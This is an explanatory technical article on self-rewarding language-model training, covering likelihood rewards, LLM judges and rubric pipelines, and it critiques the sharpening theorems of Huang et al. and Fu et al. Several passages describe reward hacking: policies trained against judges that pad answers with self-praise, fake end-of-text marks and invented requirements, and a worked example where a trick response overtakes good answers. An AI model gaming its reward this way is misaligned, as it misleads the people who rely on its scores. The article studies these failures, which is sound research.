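# Can a language model judge its own outputs? What self-reward guarantees require when the reward is an LLM judge or a rubric pipeline

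## How a model can supply its own reward

Self-rewarding means training a language model on scores that the model itself produces. In a close variant, a second language model produces the scores. Developers use such scores for tasks that have no answer key. A program can run code or check a sum, but it cannot check an essay or medical advice that way, and human raters are slow and expensive. Model scores are much cheaper. It is less clear whether training on them improves the answers or only raises their scores, and the strongest proofs that it works apply to one special kind of score that developers mostly do not use.

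A user submits a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The model writes the response in short pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. A reward, r(x, y), is a number assigned to a response, and true quality, r*(x, y), is what the designer wants that number to measure. The designer needs a reward because true quality usually cannot be observed during training.

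### From scores to a new policy

Training shifts probability toward responses with high rewards. The standard objective adds a price for moving too far:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the new policy of log(π_new/π_old). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution:

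π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the old policy gives a good answer 20% and a bad one 80%, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1 the good answer rises to 40%, at β = 0.5 to 65%, and at β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. So a small β means strong optimisation. (Some authors write it the other way round: Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, put 1/β in front of the penalty.) The formula multiplies probabilities that are already there, and a response that the old policy never produces stays at zero whatever its reward.

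There are several ways to approximate this update in practice. The simplest is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model's weights, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) also studies a version that fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r = β log(π_new/π_old) + β log Z(x). The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO adjusts the policy so that this implied difference favours the preferred response, with no separate reward model and no sampling during the update.

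*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt during training (64 in that work). Each response gets a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the two score +1.73 and the six score −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The objective caps how much of this change it rewards in one step and includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the comparison within the group replaces a second network that older methods trained to predict rewards. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their scores are all zero and the group provides no reward signal for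 training.

Some runs omit the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default because it had not improved their results, and *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) omits it too. These runs have no β, so the exact formula is an idealisation for them, and training longer has roughly the same effect as using a smaller β.

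### Where the number comes from

All these methods accept any reward. The examples below score the response "Air scatters blue light more than red" to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The scores are invented, but each follows a scheme that researchers use.

A likelihood reward is the log-probability that the policy assigns to its own response. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.9%, the reward is ln 0.009, or about −4.7. The reward is high when the policy was likely to write the response, and no step checks whether the response makes sense. Huang et al. and Fu et al. prove their guarantees for this reward.

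A judge reward is a score that a language model writes when prompted with the question, the response and scoring instructions. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a five-point additive scale, with the first point for relevance and the last for expert, closely tailored work. The answer about scattering covers little beyond the basics, so it would plausibly earn 3.

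A rubric pipeline splits the verdict up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one variant a judge then answers yes or no on every criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A miniature rubric for the sky might ask whether the response

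- states that air scatters blue light more than red (essential, weight 1.0),
- says that the light comes from the Sun (important, 0.7),
- explains why the sky is not violet (optional, 0.3),
- avoids the claim that the sky mirrors the sea (pitfall, 0.9).

The response meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, which makes 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Adding a wrong answer to which the policy happens to give 2% shows how far the rewards can differ:

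| Reward | "Air scatters blue light more than red." | "It reflects the sea." |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Prompted verdict, 0 to 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rubric, 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0 |

A policy that has learned a popular error will show this pattern under the likelihood reward, and the update will strengthen the error. The judge and the rubric can also fail, through a wrong verdict or a badly chosen criterion, but those failures need not depend on how often the error appears in the policy's own output.

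Calling a judge "external" describes where its score comes from, not whose weights produce it. When the policy acts as its own judge, it responds to a different prompt, and the reward is the score it writes there. Two policies could assign identical probabilities to every answer about the sky and still write different scores under the judge's instructions, so π(y|x) does not determine the reward. The same holds when the reward uses the judge's probabilities. Liu and colleagues average the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the judge gives to that score rather than to the response being judged.

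Huang and colleagues count both a model's verdicts on its own output and the log-probability it assigns to that output as "self-reward", since neither uses outside feedback. This usage is reasonable, but it can lead readers to miss that their theorems cover only log-probability.

Whose weights a rubric pipeline uses does little to determine whether its reward is external in the sense above. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, OpenAI's models wrote the criteria and gave the verdicts, while the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from another developer. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, the policy writes its own rubric before it answers, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer satisfies that rubric. The rewards in both pipelines are external.

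### The first self-rewarding models

The method in its present form starts with Yuan and colleagues, who used Llama 2 70B, an open model. They began with human data consisting of 3,200 instructions with good responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. They included only grading examples whose grades agreed with human rankings. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1.

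M1 then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on the five-point scale. The researchers averaged the grades and paired the best response with the worst, dropping the pair if the two tied. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 wrote and graded responses in the same way, and training it on the resulting 6,942 pairs produced M3. The paper describes three iterations, but only the last two used DPO on the model's own grades.

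The models' answers improved by the measures of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. In their own blind comparisons on 50 instructions, the authors also preferred the later models' answers. The models improved as judges too, agreeing with human rankings of pairs 78.7% of the time for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3.

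Two details qualify this result. First, the average response more than doubled in length between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with estimated quality, and that they had not established whether reward hacking can occur in their loop. Second, most of the gain in judging came before the loop started. A model fine-tuned on the instructions alone agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the human-checked grading examples raised agreement by more than 13 points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3.

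The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more than either. When a different five-point prompt described the grades as a choice between quality levels, the instruction-only model's score fell from 65.1% to 26.6%, with the same weights and test responses. A likelihood reward has no judge prompt, which is one reason results about it do not automatically carry over to LLM judges. Fu and colleagues cite this work as the origin of self-rewarding models and set out to explain their success, but the reward they analyse is log π(y|x), which they use as a proxy for the model's own assessment of quality.

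Later work has moved toward explicit criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen methods, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and connects those that revise their rubrics during training to the self-rewarding loop. The five additive points were already a kind of rubric, but the judge gave only a total score.

### What it means to judge reliably

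The 81.7% agreement measures how often the judge correctly ranks two given responses from a fixed, human-written dataset. During training, however, the judge scores only what the policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on other text may mislead when that text differs substantially from the policy's outputs. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs is therefore a separate property, and it changes as the policy changes.

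Neither property guarantees training value, meaning that optimising the judge's score raises true quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models both for selecting outputs and for training. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on its fixed benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. In reinforcement learning with 17 of them, benchmark accuracy separated the weak models from the rest but predicted little else. Some top scorers gave poor results when the policy came from a different base model. The paper concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

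A judge's rewards can be of little use for training because they barely differ between responses. A judge that gives every better response 0.501 and every worse one 0.500 is perfectly accurate, but Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain grows without limit as the variance of the reward over the policy's responses shrinks. The rewards can also steer training in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that agreed with 90.0% of the pairwise verdicts of a much stronger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, yet a policy trained against it ended in severe reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge. A judge that reasoned before its verdict reached 94.8% agreement, and the policy trained against it scored well with the gold judge, but largely by using fake end-of-text marks, invented requirements and praise for its own answer.

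A calculation on invented numbers shows how high accuracy and bad training fit together. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Leave out the noise and make the bias rare. Half of a policy's responses are good (true quality 1), 49.9% are plainly poor (0), and 0.1% contain a trick such as a closing paragraph of self-praise (also 0). The judge scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0. A fixed test made of these samples, each pair with one good response and one bad, gives the judge an accuracy of 99.8%, because only one bad response in 500 has the trick. The exact update then gives:

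| | Good | Poor | Trick | Mean judge score | True quality | Accuracy on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 14% |
| β = 0.05 | 90.2% | under 0.1% | 9.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 | under 0.1% |
| β = 0.02 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

Mild optimisation helps a great deal here. Stronger optimisation keeps raising the judge's score while true quality collapses, yet the judge's accuracy on the fixed test stays at 99.8%. Its accuracy on new samples falls well before this collapse, while true quality is still near its best, because training has already removed most of the poor responses that the judge could recognise.

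The collapse requires the trick to outscore a good answer. If the judge had scored both at 0.8, the ratio of tricks to good answers would have stayed at 1 to 500 for every β, and true quality would have approached 99.8%. The collapse also requires enough optimization pressure to find the trick. Best-of-16 selection would sample it in 1.6% of cases and best-of-1,000 in 63%, which may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results so much better than training results.

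## What is proved when the reward is the model's own likelihood

In the invented example above, training went wrong because the judge scored a trick higher than a good answer, which nobody could have predicted without knowing the judge's errors. When the reward is the model's own likelihood, the highest-scoring response is always the mode, the response with the highest probability under the policy. Researchers can therefore state in advance where training should end and count the samples needed to get there. But the reward is defined without reference to true quality, so the theorems prove nothing about quality.

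### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own outputs gains no new information, but Huang and colleagues argue that it gains computationally. A model can quickly compute the log-probability of an existing response. Finding the response with the highest log-probability is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. They prove that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, using an artificial model whose most likely response encodes the answer to a classic hard problem, which is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Training can do the search in advance, so that ordinary sampling later returns what the search would have found, a process they call sharpening.

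The usual shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step but can miss the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely endings follow A while only one follows B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response of probability 0.06, although the response starting with B has probability 0.4. The paper proves that greedy decoding always finds the mode when the mode's probability is above one half, which makes one half a natural target for training.

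In this framework, training succeeds if the resulting policy is (ε, δ)-sharpened, meaning that on all but a fraction ε of prompts it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the most likely response of the base model (the policy before training). The definition does not require that response to be correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a tacit assumption of their approach that the most likely response is worth finding.

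### The role of coverage

Sampling can only find a mode that the policy sometimes produces. The quantity that matters is

κ0 = average over prompts of 1 / π_0(y*(x)|x)

where π_0 is the base model and y*(x) is its mode. Huang and colleagues call this the coverage coefficient, and Fu and colleagues call it the policy condition number. If the mode has probability p, a sampler needs 1/p draws on average to see it once, so κ0 is an average waiting time.

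κ0, the average over prompts of one divided by the mode's probability, grows fast with the mode's length. If every prompt has a 100-token mode whose tokens each have probability 0.9, the mode's total probability is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, and κ0 is about 37,600. Doubling the length squares κ0, to 1.4 billion. At the original 100 tokens, raising the probability per token to 0.99 lowers κ0 to 2.7. A few hard prompts can also dominate the average. If the mode has a probability of one in a million on 1% of prompts and is nearly certain on the rest, κ0 is still about 10,000.

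In best-of-N selection, ln(1/ρ)/p draws include the mode with probability at least 1 − ρ. A 95% chance takes about 300 draws when p is 0.01, and about 113,000 in the 100-token example. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their results that relax the requirement by accepting any response nearly as likely as the mode. They suggest that κ0 may be small in practice because other work finds that ordinary models sample good answers fairly often, but that evidence doesn't show how often models sample the one exact string that κ0 depends on.

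A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this dependence in general if all it can do is sample responses and read off their probabilities. For some classes of models, any such algorithm that lifts the base model's mode above one half on all but a fraction ε of prompts needs at least about

m ≳ κ0 · log|Π| / ε²

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and log|Π| measures how rich that set is. The proof builds a model that is uninformative on most prompts. On the rare informative ones it spreads its probability almost evenly over many responses, with one response about twice as likely as each of the others. An algorithm that has not sampled the favoured response can only guess which one it is.

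Huang and colleagues then analyse two ways to train toward the mode. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the responses that best-of-N selection picks. The other uses the algorithms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with log-probability in place of the feedback. The simplest form of this second method needs only two responses per prompt and fits the reward difference implied by DPO to the actual difference in log-probability. In the table, L is log|Π|, γ is the margin between the mode and its closest competitor, and the sample counts omit logarithmic factors in the other quantities.

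| Version | Samples needed | Needs a margin |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, same N for every prompt | κ0 · L / (δ ε²) | no |
| SFT, N adapted to each prompt | κ0 · L / (δ ε) | no |
| RLHF with DPO | C · L³ / (γ² δ² ε²) | yes |
| RLHF with exploration | S · L / (γ² δ² ε²) | yes |

The SFT version with a fixed N matches the lower bound when δ is a constant. Adapting N gets below that bound because the bound assumes the same number of responses for every prompt. In the DPO row, C bounds the average likelihood ratio between any policy in Π and the base model, and it is at least as large as κ0.

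The RLHF versions depend on the margin because they work through expected reward. If the mode has probability 0.50 and its closest competitor 0.49, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.02, so a policy can put all its weight on the competitor and lose almost no reward. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it returns the mode whenever the mode is in the batch, however small its lead.

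Exploration adds a bonus that pushes training toward responses the base model rarely writes. It replaces κ0 with S, a measure of how hard the set of policies is to explore. For linear softmax models, in which d known features determine the probabilities, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d, even in cases where the SFT version needs exponentially many. This result is more a proof of concept than a practical method because, as Huang and colleagues point out, anyone who knew the parameters of such a model could write down the sharpened version directly.

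### What sharpening did in experiments

The first test involved no training. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt from seven models from 2023 and 2024 (small Phi, Llama and Mistral models, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) and selected the response with the highest log-probability. The six tasks were school mathematics (GSM8k), harder mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

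For every model and task, the selected response was right more often than a plain sample. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task, and on each task at least one model improved, but in some cases accuracy fell as N grew. The paper gives two reasons for this. Some models, such as the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, did so badly on a task that their log-probabilities were a poor guide to the answer. Log-probability also favours short responses, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number no greater than one. On GSM8k, this led gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to skip the written reasoning it needed.

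The theorems concern raw log-probability, but two other self-rewards that need no judge, log-probability per token and a majority vote over final answers, generally produced larger gains in the experiments. The experiments did not include a judge.

Huang and colleagues then trained two of the models on their own best-of-50 responses:

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding | Gain in log-likelihood |
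|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% (± 2.4) | 48.3 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% (± 1.1) | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% (± 5.6) | 5.7 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, GSM8k | 1.8% (± 0.6) | 1.5 |

All four improved, so training can store at least part of the search in the weights. But these cases were favourable, because the researchers chose combinations on which best-of-50 selection had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Even so, the trained Phi model fell short of best-of-50 selection, and the Mistral model took about 90% of its training steps to recover from an initial drop.

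### Repeating the update

In those experiments the reward stayed fixed at the base model's log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues analyse a loop in which each new policy supplies the reward for the next round. Despite the 1/β in their stated objective, their proof multiplies the KL penalty by β, and only that reading fits the theorem's condition that β be at most about 1/√n. With the reward log π_t, the exact update from round t to round t + 1 is then

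π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1 this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Take a prompt with three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Round 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Round 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Round 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

After two rounds, accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 87% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 11% if B is correct. Fu and colleagues' theorem counts a prompt as a success when the final policy gives its own mode a probability above 1 − δ, whichever answer is correct. With δ = 0.2, both cases are successes after round 2. If B is correct, more rounds cannot fix the mistake, because the exact update never changes the ranking of the answers.

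The loop can still raise accuracy over many prompts. Suppose that every prompt has these three probabilities, and that the right answer is A on some prompts and B on all the others. Before training, the policy is right 50% of the time on the A prompts and 30% of the time on the B prompts. After many rounds, it is right on nearly all the A prompts and almost none of the B prompts. Overall accuracy rises if A is right on more than 37.5% of prompts. The value of the loop therefore depends on how often the mode is correct, which has to be measured because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

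Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds align the model with its own confident outputs rather than with any outside preference. But they also describe the outcome as robust alignment, which is a much stronger claim. By their criterion, a policy that answered "blue" to every prompt with certainty would be a complete success. Huang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which at least ties success to the base model's mode.

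A theorem about how well outputs meet an outside standard needs a reward that reflects that standard. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* assumes that each round trains only on outputs that pass a reward check, and derives finite-sample guarantees for the expected reward. In that model, a better policy produces more outputs that pass the check, which gives the next round more data, until progress levels off. Sun et al. (2026) take a more descriptive approach in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They fit a model of the training trajectory to experiments and estimate the limit that self-improvement approaches.

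### The bounds for one round and for many

Fu and colleagues first ask how badly a single round can go. They take the lower bound on samples from the sharpening paper and solve it for the failure rate. With n samples, the fraction of prompts on which the mode ends up with a probability of one half or less is, in the worst case, at least of order

√(κ0 · log|Π| / n)

up to logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants and log|Π|, a κ0 of 37,600 calls for about 3.8 million samples to bring this down to 10%. When κ0 is about as large as n, the failure rate stays at a constant level.

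The final line of the published statement mistakenly refers to the trained policy's own mode, whereas the proof constructs cases in which the trained policy fails to find the base model's mode. The bound as written cannot hold for every algorithm, because an algorithm that returns one arbitrary answer with certainty always finds its own mode. The bound does hold for the base model's mode, as in the original.

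The paper also links this failure to greedy decoding, but it overstates the result when it concludes that a policy with a low-confidence mode is certain to produce poor output. The proof constructs one policy on which greedy decoding fails, but greedy decoding succeeds on some others with equally improbable modes. In the 100-token example, every token of the mode is the most probable one at its step, so greedy decoding always finds the mode, even though the mode's probability is 0.000027.

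The main theorem covers T rounds with n samples in each. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the samples,

P_x[ π_T(y*_T(x)|x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ 1/(γ δ √n) · [ 1/√c + √κ0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The left side is the fraction of prompts on which the final policy gives its own mode, y*_T, a probability of 1 − δ or less. The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on |Π|. For a fixed γ and c, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, which is the usual rate for statistical estimates. The theorem needs the following conditions:

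- The reward is exactly log π_t(y|x). There is no noise in it and no separate step that could return a wrong value.
- Π contains the exact solution of the training objective (realizability). A loop needs this in every round, since each round has a new solution. Huang and colleagues show that it can fail even for two-token responses, with a class of models in which no member gives the base model's mode more than one half.
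- Every prompt has a unique mode.
- The mode leads its closest competitor by at least γ in log-probability, on every prompt and in every round. In the three-answer example the lead is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, and the exact update doubles it each round. Near-synonyms at 0.50 and 0.49 would push γ down to 0.02 and make the bound 25 times larger, even if they occurred on only one prompt.
- The mode has a probability of at least c, again on every prompt and in every round. This is the minimum confidence.
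- The average likelihood ratio between the newly trained policy and the old one is at most a constant times κ0. Fu and colleagues do not list this as an assumption. Their proof cites a lemma by Huang and colleagues, but the lemma covers only the exact solution of the objective. For the policies that training might actually return, the original paper assumes the bound.

Fu and colleagues extend the result from a finite Π to linear softmax models, where a factor of about d^(3/2) replaces the dependence on |Π|. They consider extending it to full transformer networks an open problem.

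### The proof in three steps

The first step uses the shortfall in reward to bound how much probability the new policy puts on responses other than the old policy's mode. In the first round, let G be the average log-probability of the old policy's mode minus that of the new policy's responses, both measured under the old policy. Every other response scores at least γ below the mode, so the new policy puts at most G/γ of its probability on other responses, averaged over prompts. It therefore puts δ or more on them for at most a fraction G/(γδ) of prompts. In the three-answer example, G is 0.22 after one round and γ is 0.51, so the average probability away from the mode is at most 0.43, and its actual value is 0.34.

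The proof still has to bound G. The training data come from the old policy, and on such data n samples determine the new policy's implied rewards to within an error of order 1/√n. But G depends on the mode and on the new policy's responses, which may be rare in the data. Moving the error bound from one distribution to the other multiplies it by the square root of an average likelihood ratio. For a policy that always answers with the mode, that average is exactly κ0. The result is

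G ≲ √κ0 · log(n|Π|/ρ) / √n + β log κ0

The last term comes from the KL penalty, which limits how far the new policy moves from the original. This term is small when β is at most about 1/√n.

Step two follows the condition number from round to round. Write κ_t for the average of one divided by the probability of the mode after round t. Step one limits how often that quantity can be large, and the definition of c caps it at 1/c. Adding up the possible values gives an inequality of the form

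κ_t ≤ M + K √κ_{t−1}

where M is 1 + 1/c and K shrinks as n grows.

Step three uses the square root in the inequality to bound the sequence. The inequality has a fixed point U, and a sequence that starts above U moves down toward it, its distance from U shrinking by a factor of about 1 + √(nc) in each round. Fu and colleagues insert the resulting bound on κ_{T−1} into step one for the final round. The term 1/√c in the theorem comes from U, and the term with κ0 is what remains of the initial distance from U.

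### How much the extra rounds gain

Fu and colleagues' definitions do not support their conclusion that iteration overcomes a poor start. They base this conclusion on the exponential decay of the κ0 term and on their claim that the other term does not depend on the base model. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its definitions and intermediate results.

The constant c is the smallest probability of the mode over all prompts and all rounds, including round 0, the base model itself. So one divided by the probability of the base model's mode is at most 1/c on every prompt, and its average κ0 is at most 1/c too. The bracket in the theorem is therefore 1/√c plus something between 0 and 1/√c:

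1/√c ≤ bracket ≤ 2/√c for every T ≥ 1

All the rounds after the first together improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two. What remains is at least √κ0, so the bound still depends on the poor start. If every prompt resembles the 100-token example, 1/√c is at least 194. With a million samples per round and γ = δ = 0.5, the bound on the failure rate then never drops below 0.78, even without the omitted constants and logarithms.

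The same problem affects the paper's estimate of the number of rounds needed to suppress the starting point, log(cκ0) / log(1 + √(nc)). Since cκ0 is at most 1, the numerator is never positive, and the formula gives zero rounds or fewer. The problem arises in step three of the proof. U is larger than 1 + 1/c and κ0 is at most 1/c, so the sequence never starts above the fixed point, and the iterations have no excess to remove.

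The theorem doesn't establish the escape, but iteration may still achieve it. The failure rate can fall a great deal even when its upper bound barely improves, and the three-answer example does concentrate quickly. The theorem also cannot explain why self-rewarding experiments gain most in their early rounds and then level off, although Fu and colleagues present that pattern as support.

Leaving round 0 out of the definition of c does not repair the theorem, because the new definition assumes the increase in the mode's probability that the theorem was supposed to prove. Suppose κ_0 is 37,600 but the mode has a probability of at least 0.25 on every prompt from round 1 onward. With a million samples per round, the bracket falls from 196 at T = 1 to about 11 at T = 2 and 2.4 at T = 3, which looks like the advertised escape. But the new definition also implies that κ_1 is at most 4. It therefore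 assumes that one update raised the probability of every mode from about 0.000027 to at least 0.25.

A better repair starts inside the published proof. Let A be the bound on G/γ from step one, that is, on the average probability away from the mode. If A is below 1 − c, step two first arrives at

κ_t ≤ 1 + A/c + A · ln((1 − c)(1 − A)/(Ac))

The authors then simplify this by adding 1/c to the right-hand side. That makes it weaker than the bound κ_t ≤ 1/c, which holds by definition, and the gain from iteration disappears. Keeping the sharper inequality brings it back. Take κ0 = 100 and c = 0.01, ignore the KL term, and choose n so that A equals 0.01 · √κ_{t−1}:

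| Round | Bound on κ before the round | Bound on average probability away from the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 11.7 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.8% |

The last column levels off near 1.7%, so the extra rounds improve the guarantee about sixfold, with round 0 included in c. The calculation relies on every assumption above, including a floor c that holds in all later rounds. It also needs the first round to go reasonably well. If κ0 is as large as n, A starts at 1 or more, because γ is at most 1 in any case of interest. The sharper inequality then no longer applies, and the later rounds have no useful starting bound to improve. Fu and colleagues introduced iteration to handle this case.

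## Whether a model's confidence matches correctness

Sharpening makes a model's most probable responses even more probable. This improves the model only if, among its responses to a given prompt, the more probable ones are correct more often. The theorems do not include this condition, and whether it holds depends on the model and the prompts. Researchers have tested it mostly on mathematics, where they can check the effect of training against an answer key.

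### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

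The update moves probability between responses to the same prompt, so the confidence score has to separate right from wrong among those responses. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how figures pooled across prompts can hide a score's failure to do this. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, nine responses are right and all ten have a certainty score of 1. On the second, one is right and all ten score 0. If someone randomly draws one right and one wrong response from the pool of twenty, the right one has the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But the score can't distinguish right from wrong responses within either question, because all ten have the same score.

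Zhou and colleagues then tested both abilities in five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using four measures of certainty. When a right and a wrong response to the same question were compared, the right one had higher certainty 53% to 62% of the time, depending on the measure, where chance is 50%. When two questions were compared, the one the model answered more accurately had higher certainty 66% to 74% of the time. The measure closest to a likelihood reward, the average log-probability of the top token at each step, did worst within questions, falling to 47% for one of the Gemma models. Certainty is thus a better guide to how hard a question is for a model than to which response is right.

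A stronger kind of calibration does support the premise. If the probabilities of the final answers are calibrated, answers with probability 0.5 are right half the time. In the earlier example with three answers (probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), ordinary sampling would then be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and always choosing the likeliest answer would be right 50% of the time. But this gain is an average, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets worse on every prompt where its likeliest answer is wrong.

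### Rewards made from confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the premise in training. It compares training on an answer key with training on five rewards that don't need one. One is a majority vote, in which the policy answers a problem several times and each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. This avoids one weakness of the likelihood reward, because differently worded solutions with the same final answer are counted together, even if each one is improbable. The other four rewards are computed from token probabilities.

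| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most samples | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |

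The probability reward is the exponential of the likelihood reward, and trajectory-level entropy is the likelihood reward divided by length. Dividing by length removes the preference for short responses, but it lets the policy raise the average by padding a response with predictable text.

For the majority vote, He and colleagues prove a theorem about where training ends. The exact update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β), so that the answer's total share p becomes

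p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With repetition, p converges to 1. In the limit, the policy gives only the base model's most common answer, and the different solutions leading to it keep their original proportions relative to one another. The theorem holds whether or not that answer is correct.

The convergence result assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes progress. For progress, the main text assumes only that p rises at each step, which is too weak because p can keep rising yet level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a sufficient assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. The stated convergence rate, e^(−1/β), applies only if every update covers the whole distance.

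When a model was trained separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answer to each problem never changed. Its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

He and colleagues also say that all such rewards sharpen the initial distribution, but they only sketch the argument for the other rewards. They claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward, except under self-certainty. The claim also fails for rewards that average over tokens. A one-token response with probability 0.5 is more probable than a ten-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 (0.35 in total), but its average log-probability is lower, at −0.69 against −0.11. For these rewards, the evidence for sharpening comes from the experiments.

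### Early gains and later collapse

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight responses per problem. At first, training with the majority vote as the reward worked as well as training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks, and at times better. Then accuracy on the benchmarks fell while the vote reward kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of reward errors, reports that in one of these runs the share of responses that received the correct reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

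He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Training eventually degraded under nearly all settings. The most stable combination lasted around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

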